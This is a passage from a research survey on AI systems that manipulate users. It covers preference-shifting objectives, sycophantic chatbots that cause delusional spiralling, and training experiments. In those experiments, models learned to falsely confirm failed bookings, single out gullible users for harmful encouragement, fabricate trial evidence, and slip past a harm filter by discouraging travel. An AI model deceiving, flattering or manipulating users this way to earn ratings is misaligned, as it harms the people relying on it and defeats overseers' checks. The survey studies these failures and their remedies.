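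Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, and it earns reward for doing so under his initial preferences. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and would score it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its reward is still based on what he wanted at the start.

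The paper compares eight objectives in all, and each goes wrong in at least one simple case.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | It converts Bob at any horizon above two |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | It converts Bob even at a horizon of one, for 100 points instead of 10 |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | It locks in bad starting points and makes Derek a poet |
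| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been by then without the system | It still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person as they are, but the system may not alter how they develop | It often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic | The person as they are, one step at a time | It still favours clickbait, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged | One version that the designers treat as authoritative | Designers have to pick the version, and ambitious Derek would be a bad pick |
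| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

The last objective is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence, as in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the system may do nothing.

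These failures occur in invented cases and vary in severity. The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD avoid clearly bad influence in the paper's examples, mostly by recommending inaction. Inaction might be tolerable for a news feed, but it is much less so for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

A deeper reason to doubt that a better formula would settle the matter is that any formula using only the mathematical structure must treat cases with the same structure alike, even if people would judge them differently. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores it at +100 and wants the nudges to continue even on days when she will resent them. The numbers and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's, but many people would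 want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone.

The model seems to leave out what makes the two cases different. The conspiracy content misleads Bob, while the exercise gives Diana accurate information about how exercise feels. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about how one's own preferences change, and they suggest adding this. However, they doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people in practice. Bob's answer about what influence is acceptable would also depend on whether designers asked him before or after his preferences changed.

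### Short-sighted training

Converting Bob increases the total reward only over three or more steps, so a designer might train the system to consider only the next step. Earlier work on recommender systems found several problems with this idea.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the people it predicts badly. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in its own inputs. Such changes can be good, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash.

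The paper distinguishes whether an incentive is present, hidden or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour. Short-sighted training aims to hide the incentive but doesn't remove it.

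A change in training that seems unrelated can reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested programs that had to predict two random numbers. Each number averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary training produced the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often guessed above 0.5, although the measure of success hadn't changed, because copies that happened to make their later predictions easier had better scores when the worst were replaced.

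In a simulated news feed, the same method made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating programs among separate environments, so that no program stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated feed.

Short-sighted systems also influence people without planning to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained over a long horizon drove their tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. They proposed that designers use a model fitted to past user behaviour to predict such shifts before deployment, then compare them with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust. One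 candidate is how tastes would develop if the feed were random, which stands in for having no recommender.

The comparison estimates how much the user would have enjoyed the same items with the safe tastes. Suppose a week's videos are worth 80 points to a user whose tastes the feed has shaped, but would have been worth 30 to the same user after a week of random videos. The 50-point gap is a warning sign. The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse on this kind of measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for the gap. The measure is deliberately cautious, and it would also flag a feed that had taught someone to love opera. These percentages come from simulated users, so they show that the method can work but not how much real feeds change people.

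Carroll and colleagues later explained why researchers had disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time to recover any reward given up to influence the user. But it also excludes delayed harms from the objective. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes the user's trust over time, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to build addictive habits that a short-sighted system would never discover.

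It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, each according to the predicted watch time for the whole session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of the system's choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up close to one trained over the long horizon from the start, even though choosing one video at a time looks short-sighted.

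### How agreement can mislead an ideal reasoner

Bob's feed is rewarded for changing him, but a system can also change what people believe without being rewarded for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one such case, delusional spiralling, in which long chatbot conversations leave a user dangerously confident of something outlandish.

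The model concerns one yes-or-no question. In the paper's illustration, vaccines are either safe, which is the truth, or dangerous, and the user begins at 50% for each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
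3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

In simplified form, the rule is

new belief in H ∝ P(report | H) × old belief in H

where H is one of the two answers and P(report | H) is how likely she thinks she would be to hear this report if H were true. That likelihood depends on how she thinks the chatbot chooses its reports. If she believes it picks at random and reports truthfully, a report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. One such report takes her from 50% to 60% confidence in danger, and a second takes her to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety she is over 99% confident, which the paper counts as a catastrophic spiral.

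An impartial chatbot would report danger only 40% of the time, so her belief would tend to move towards the truth. A sycophantic one reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. She treats this agreement as new evidence, becomes more confident, voices the opinion more often and hears it confirmed again. The chatbot is not trying to convince her of anything in particular, so the same process can by chance make her confident of the truth.

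Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when even a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users ended up sure of the falsehood. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled users, but less often than a sycophantic one at the same rate, because its falsehoods didn't depend on the user's opinions.

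Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the paper's settings, the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of pointing to danger. When the user says she is worried, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can confirm her worry if at least one piece points to danger, which happens 64% of the time. When she says vaccines are safe, it reports danger only if both pieces point to danger, which happens 16% of the time.

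These figures imply a tipping point when her belief in danger is about 71%. Below that level, she hears more reports of safety than of danger on average, which tends to bring her back toward the truth. Above it, she hears more reports of danger, and each makes the next more likely. Three more reports of danger than of safety are enough to raise her belief from 50% to 77%. An unlucky start can therefore be hard to undo even though every statement she hears is true. This is a precise version of the bank chatbot that selects true facts, except that here the selection depends on the customer's own opinion.

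This ideal user is wrong about how the chatbot works, so the paper also tests a second user who knows that it may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often. She does far better. If the chatbot is sycophantic most of the time, she notices, discounts what it tells her and stays unsure. But when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful sycophant was more effective against her than the one that invented evidence, probably because selecting true facts is harder to detect than making up false ones.

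The result for the second user is more surprising, but the effect is necessarily small, because someone who updates correctly on accurate assumptions will rarely become 99% sure of a falsehood. In this model, her chance of doing so can't exceed about 1% when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the increases are small, but reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

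They also go too far in describing their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how robust we can expect people to be. The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, while a real one can ask a doctor. And a stubborn person who barely changes her mind after each report would spiral less than the first user, who trusts the chatbot completely. The model does show that flattery can produce false certainty without any lapse in logic, and that checking each statement for accuracy isn't a sufficient safeguard.

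### From a rewarded strategy to actual behaviour

A system trained on an objective that rewards manipulation may still not learn to manipulate. The calculations for Bob find the best possible policy, but training may not reach it. A system that shows one conspiracy video loses 100 points, and a second video only brings the total back to zero, so the system will never discover the net gain unless it sometimes continues to a third step. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive may be present and even revealed without the learner pursuing it, because the strategy is too hard to learn or an easier way to score is available.

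Such strategies sometimes emerge in training. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a safety-trained model that became manipulative after further training to win users' thumbs-up.

The assumptions about the user matter at least as much. In the example, one video is certain to convert Bob. Suppose instead that each video has a 10% chance of converting him, and that the system loses 100 points each time it shows him one in his natural state. Trying to convert him then increases the system's expected reward only if the horizon is at least 14 steps, instead of three. If Bob deletes the app after the first video and the system earns nothing more from him, trying doesn't increase the reward at any horizon. Converting him would also gain the system nothing if he then disliked everything it did.

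It is also unclear which objective describes a real product. Carroll and colleagues list the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings under both the final and the myopic objective, depending on what counts as a step. They note that flattery in chatbots and clickbait in feeds are consistent with their analysis, but a theory of changing preferences is not needed to explain flattery that wins a good rating for a single reply. The models' more distinctive prediction is that systems trained over longer horizons will accept a worse reaction from a user now to make that user more rewarding later. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with people whose system was trained over a shorter horizon.

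## Experiments that train models for approval or persuasion

An objective may reward manipulation without the system learning to manipulate during training. To see how often systems do learn it, researchers have rewarded language models for winning approval, beating a competitor or changing a belief, and then examined how the models earned those rewards. The three experiments below use small models and simulated users, and language models do most of the judging.

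### Rewarding a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta with 8 billion weights and some safety training behind it. It talked to simulated users in four settings:

- In the therapy setting, a user with a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft wanted encouragement to give in to it.
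- In the booking setting, a user asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see.
- In the advice setting, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
- In the politics setting, a user asked a question that gave away their own opinion.

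The simulated user was usually another copy of Llama, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then trained the model to reply more like the good examples and less like the bad ones, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge most of the resulting behaviour.

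Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the booking error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to discourage them from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and users made that choice far more often. One therapy user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

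### Finding the users who can be exploited

Most people probably don't rate a therapist higher for endorsing their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model could read notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly.

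A hypothetical example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.92, and one that encourages everyone earns 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice earns 8.02. A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the difference between 7.92 and 8.02, but training can still favor the model that targets gameable users.

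The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In one variant, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red things while the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit these users even faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another variant, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by how they talked. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the rest.

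Standard tests would have missed much of this. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. General tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so developers are best placed to find it, because they can examine a model's replies to the kinds of users it was trained on.

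The researchers also had a trained model write private notes before it replied. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the working week. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model argued in its notes that the drug would protect his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. When the profile described him as more independent, the model gave him a plan for coping without the drug. The notes look like evidence of intent, which some definitions of manipulation require, but Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. In most of the notes, the model justified harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers compare to motivated reasoning in people.

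### Remedies that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

They then had GPT-4o-mini screen each round's conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often let these conversations through, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the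 filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

Another approach is to change when users give their ratings. A traveller who is falsely told that her flight is booked may be delighted until she reaches the airport. *RLHS* (2025) reports that ratings collected straight after a consultation often misrepresent how much good it did, and that training on them pushes models away from what users want. Its method simulates what happens next before asking for a rating, so a false booking confirmation would not be rewarded. This change substantially reduced the problem.

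Having users give ratings in hindsight helps when they have since learned something the system hid. It helps much less when the system has changed what they want, because a user converted by conspiracy videos would still rate those videos highly.

### How much the simulated users prove

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. Their results therefore give little indication of how often a commercial chatbot would learn these habits. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which is hard to dispute after the mixed-population results. The behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

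The experiment also leaves open whether longer horizons produce more manipulation, as the formal models predict. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to show clearly more manipulation than with one or two steps. The manipulation they found was short-term, where a lie or a flattering answer earns a good rating almost at once.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

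Companies and campaigns are more likely to train a model to win sales or votes than to please the person it is talking to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

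For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short character sketches, some recognisably from films, such as Dorothy from Kansas, who loves her dog Toto. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for five kinds of misconduct.

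The following table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and misconduct | Qwen before and after | Llama before and after | Win rate against the untrained model (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% | 50.5%, 55.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% to 29.87% | 23.02% to 24.97% | 53.0%, 54.9% |
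| Elections: "disinformation" | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% | 53.0%, 54.9% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% to 1.86% | 0.98% to 1.37% | 57.5%, 52.4% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% | 57.5%, 52.4% |

El and Zou's most striking result is a 188.6% rise in the rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of the posts still passed the check for disinformation. On the same task, Llama's rate fell by 28.9%, from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular.

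The election figures in the abstract also need careful reading because they come from two different models. The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while both increases came from Qwen trained with the simpler method. Qwen's vote share rose by only 2.4 points.

The check for "disinformation" also doesn't reliably identify it, because GPT-4o looked only for numbers or statistics that didn't appear in the source. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. An added number might be true, and a post full of lies would pass if it contained no new figures. Populist language, such as "fight for the people", needn't be false or manipulative. In the clearest example of misconduct, from the sales task, a trained model described a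 watch case as soft, flexible silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The kind of misconduct that training produces therefore seems to depend a good deal on the audience, which limits what can be concluded from the original experiment, where the audience was made up of film characters.

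### A test on human shoppers

To check whether the gains carried over to people, El and Zou recruited participants online and showed them pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after. They kept the answers of 38 people who passed the attention checks. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The figure among simulated customers was 55.9%.

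The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and the participants judged only 49 pairs of pitches in total. The result is therefore less certain than the reported odds of about 1 in 6,400 suggest. But the agreement with the simulation is useful evidence that training on an artificial audience can produce text that people prefer.

GPT-4o flagged 2.28% of Llama's pitches as misleading before training and 2.60% after, a difference of about one pitch in 300. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, that couldn't explain a six-point advantage. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered acceptable, or from misconduct that it didn't recognise. The result is therefore not evidence that people preferred the lies, and misrepresentation looks more like a by-product of training the model to sell than the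 main reason for its gains.

### Rewarding a juror's change of mind

*Moloch's Bargain* bases its reward on a choice between two messages. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) rewards a change of belief directly and makes fabrication easier to detect. It uses records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror.

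The prosecutor makes three arguments. After each one, the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start, μ₃ is the belief after the third argument, and r_f is a score for putting the answer in the correct format. Moving the juror from 10% to 90% earns 0.8 plus a small bonus for format. The formula takes no account of whether the evidence exists.

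The neutral juror started out 50% sure of guilt, while the stubborn juror started at 10% and demanded decisive proof. With the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. After training, both models left that juror about 96% sure of guilt in an average case.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The smaller model presented false information in 73% of cases after training with the neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training with the stubborn one. Distorting real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability or verdict to arrive at) also became much more common.

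A case about a sailor's stolen bag shows how a demanding listener can lead a model to fabricate evidence. The model acted as prosecutor, and its instructions included "Be honest about what you present." After its first argument, the juror put guilt at 45% and remarked that there was no confession and no witness to the theft. In its second argument, the model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from the pub, although the trial took place before the First World War, when such video did not exist.

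A human juror would presumably have asked about the video. The simulated juror was instructed that all evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so inventing evidence was bound to work. That limits what we can learn about people from the belief shifts. But the simulated juror is a fair model of someone who trusts a source they can't check, as many chatbot users do on subjects they know little about.

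After training, both models also invented substantially more facts in two settings they had not been trained on. In one, the model played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and in the other, it played a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. The larger model invented more than twice as many facts as before. Commercial training that rewards a model for closing sales may therefore also make it less reliable when it gives health advice.

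### Deception or hallucination

A fabricated claim might be deception, if the model can identify the claim as unsupported and presents it anyway, or a hallucination, a false claim that the model treats as true. To distinguish the two, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They asked the models whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case, once with only the case and the evidence in view, and once mid-trial, just before the point where the fabrication had appeared.

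The models recognised some fabrications as false and accepted others, so both explanations have some support. Fabrications from late in training, such as surveillance video in an Old Bailey trial, were easier to recognise. But the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the same claims, and all of them did worse when returned to the role of prosecutor. Training seems to have made the models' fabrications bolder and the models worse at recognising them.

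The test can't show with certainty whether a particular false claim is a hallucination or a deception. A model that rejects a claim when asked about it may not have represented the claim as false while writing it. The distinction still matters to developers because better fact-checking should fix hallucination but not deception.

### Honest arguments also earned the reward

To test whether the models lied because nothing else worked on the juror, the researchers analysed 8,800 conversations to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with a higher final belief in guilt. They controlled for the case, the model and the instructions, so that a strategy wouldn't look effective just because models used it in cases with strong evidence.

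Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations with belief in guilt, but several strategies that the paper classes as aligned, including logical appeal, were also positively associated with it. These are correlations, and a single argument can use several strategies at once, so they don't prove that logic alone moved the juror. They suggest, though, that the reward contained no specific preference for dishonesty. Good inferences and invented confessions were rewarded in the same way, and training strengthened whichever the model happened to find and could use easily. The model can easily invent a confession in any case, but it needs suitable evidence to make a strong honest argument.

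This means a developer can avoid fabrication without giving up persuasion. But honest arguments don't by themselves prevent fabrication, because a model that has learned to reason well can get even more reward by adding a lie.

The paper's 31 "aligned" strategies, however, include time pressure, claims of scarcity, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which uses small cues that people often don't notice. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence, or as indifference to reasons, would object to several of these, so a model could score perfectly on this measure and still manipulate people by their definitions.

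### Which remedies worked on the prosecutor

The researchers tried telling the model the rules, showing it good examples, penalising misconduct, and training it to recognise fabrications. The examples were 614 conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, had argued without any misaligned strategy. The percentages below are for the smaller prosecutor first, then the larger one.

| Remedy | Misaligned strategies per case | Juror's belief shift |
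|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | Down 6.2% and 13.8% at first, then back up during training | Rose with training |
| Rules and good examples | Down 45.1% and 16.4% at first, then partly back up | Rose with training |
| Rules and a penalty | Down 56.7% and 55.3% | Up 27.3% and 26.0% |
| Rules, good examples and a penalty | Down 72.1% and 60.5% | Up 31.0% and 48.5% |
| Training to recognise fabrications | Almost the same as without it | Not the target of this remedy |

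Rules alone did not prevent fabrication. In one case, the model's reasoning included a list of the forbidden strategies and a promise to avoid them, but its argument then cited a letter dated 1 November 1849 that didn't exist. Training still rewarded fabrication and did not penalize breaking the rules.

The penalty gave it one. For every misaligned strategy that the judge found in a case, the model lost 0.3:

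r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies used)

Inventing evidence was now worthwhile only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. An invented confession might well do that, which is one reason to expect some lies to persist. Another is that the formula counts each strategy only once per case, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness incurs no further penalty for inventing five more. This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion.

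Combining the rules, the examples and the penalty gave the best results. In the stolen-bag case, a model trained this way stuck mostly to the listed evidence and still moved the juror's belief from 10% to 82% in two arguments. But on average, this approach produced considerably less persuasive models than training without a penalty or special instructions, which had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. A company that earns money from each conversion would therefore earn less with the combined approach.

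Training the models to recognise fabricated evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but barely changed how often they fabricated it themselves. This counts against the idea that they invented evidence mainly because they couldn't tell it from real evidence.

The same model played the juror and flagged misconduct, so a prosecutor might have learned to hide misconduct from that model instead of stopping it, much as Llama got past the booking filter. People who reviewed the model's misconduct verdicts on 30 conversations, some from halfway through penalty training, agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The results also followed the same pattern when a DeepSeek model played the juror. These checks make widespread evasion unlikely, though 30 conversations are too few to rule out rarer evasion.

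### Whether the reward makes manipulation necessary

These experiments show that training a model to persuade or please does not always teach it to manipulate. Llama's posts gained likes while containing fewer invented numbers, and the penalised prosecutors became more persuasive while using less than half as many misaligned strategies. The therapy model kept giving sound advice when users rewarded it.

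There is good evidence that small models usually learn some deception or flattery when the reward depends only on the outcome and these tactics work on at least part of the audience. They learn it quickly, despite earlier safety training and explicit instructions to be honest. Some remedies partly work, and the most successful one changed the reward.

Neither finding necessarily applies to commercial products. The simulated listeners were unusually easy to fool, and El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for making things up. Developers also combine many rewards in training, although OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that this can still go wrong. Nearly all the models trained in these experiments had 27 billion weights or fewer, and a more capable model might be better at finding honest arguments, or at telling lies that no judge would catch.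 Trials that test persuasion-trained chatbots on people can resolve some of this uncertainty.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

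## Trials of political persuasion by chatbots

Experiments with simulated listeners do not show how far a persuasive chatbot can change people's views. In the largest trial of this so far, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models arguing about 707 British political issues. The three experiments included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a reported total of 76,977 participants.

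### How the largest trial worked

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. Participants rated their view of an issue and explained it in writing. Most then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to change that view, and rated their view again. They could have left after two rounds for the same fee, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

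On average, a persuasive conversation left people 9.4 points out of 100 closer to the chatbot's position than the control group. Among people who initially disagreed, and so had more room to move, the effect was 15.2 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about three points more than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model, which moved them by 6.1 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its studies were smaller, and a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

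### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of only 1.6 points, though many people had expected larger models to be much more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the paper's trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

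The researchers then tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they trained two open models (whose weights anyone can download) to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This produced no detectable gain.

The second kind used a reward model, a program that scores replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given everything said so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model only chose among the drafts and did not change how the chatbot wrote them, unlike the training in the previous section's experiments, which changed the persuading model itself.

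Having the reward model choose among drafts added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for the open models. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, gained most. Its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, according to an earlier version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, and this is probably the source of the paper's headline gain of "as much as 51%". A model small enough to run on a laptop was then as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

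Instructions mattered about as much. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points, or 27% more, for models told to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the plain instruction. They may still work well when people use them, since a listener may not believe that a chatbot sympathises.

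| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero | Up 4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 | Down 2.2 |
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | 3.5 | Down 12.5 |
| Instruction to supply facts | 2.3 on average | Down 16 for the newer GPT-4o |

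### More claims and more false claims

The most persuasive versions all made more factual claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so another effect of telling a model to argue from evidence, such as a change in its tone, could account for part of the association.

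A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of claims accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were rated accurate under most instructions, but 62% were when it was told to supply facts. The researchers also selected the combinations of model, training and instructions they expected to persuade best. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

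David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). On this account, models make more false claims because they make more claims overall, and the false claims don't themselves add to persuasion. The trial gives this some support. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an advantage from lying. Better evidence comes from the comparison across all conditions, where the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

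Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, and larger open models were both more accurate and more persuasive than smaller ones. Accuracy fell when someone selected a model for persuasiveness, or instructed it to persuade, without rewarding accuracy.

### Voters in three elections

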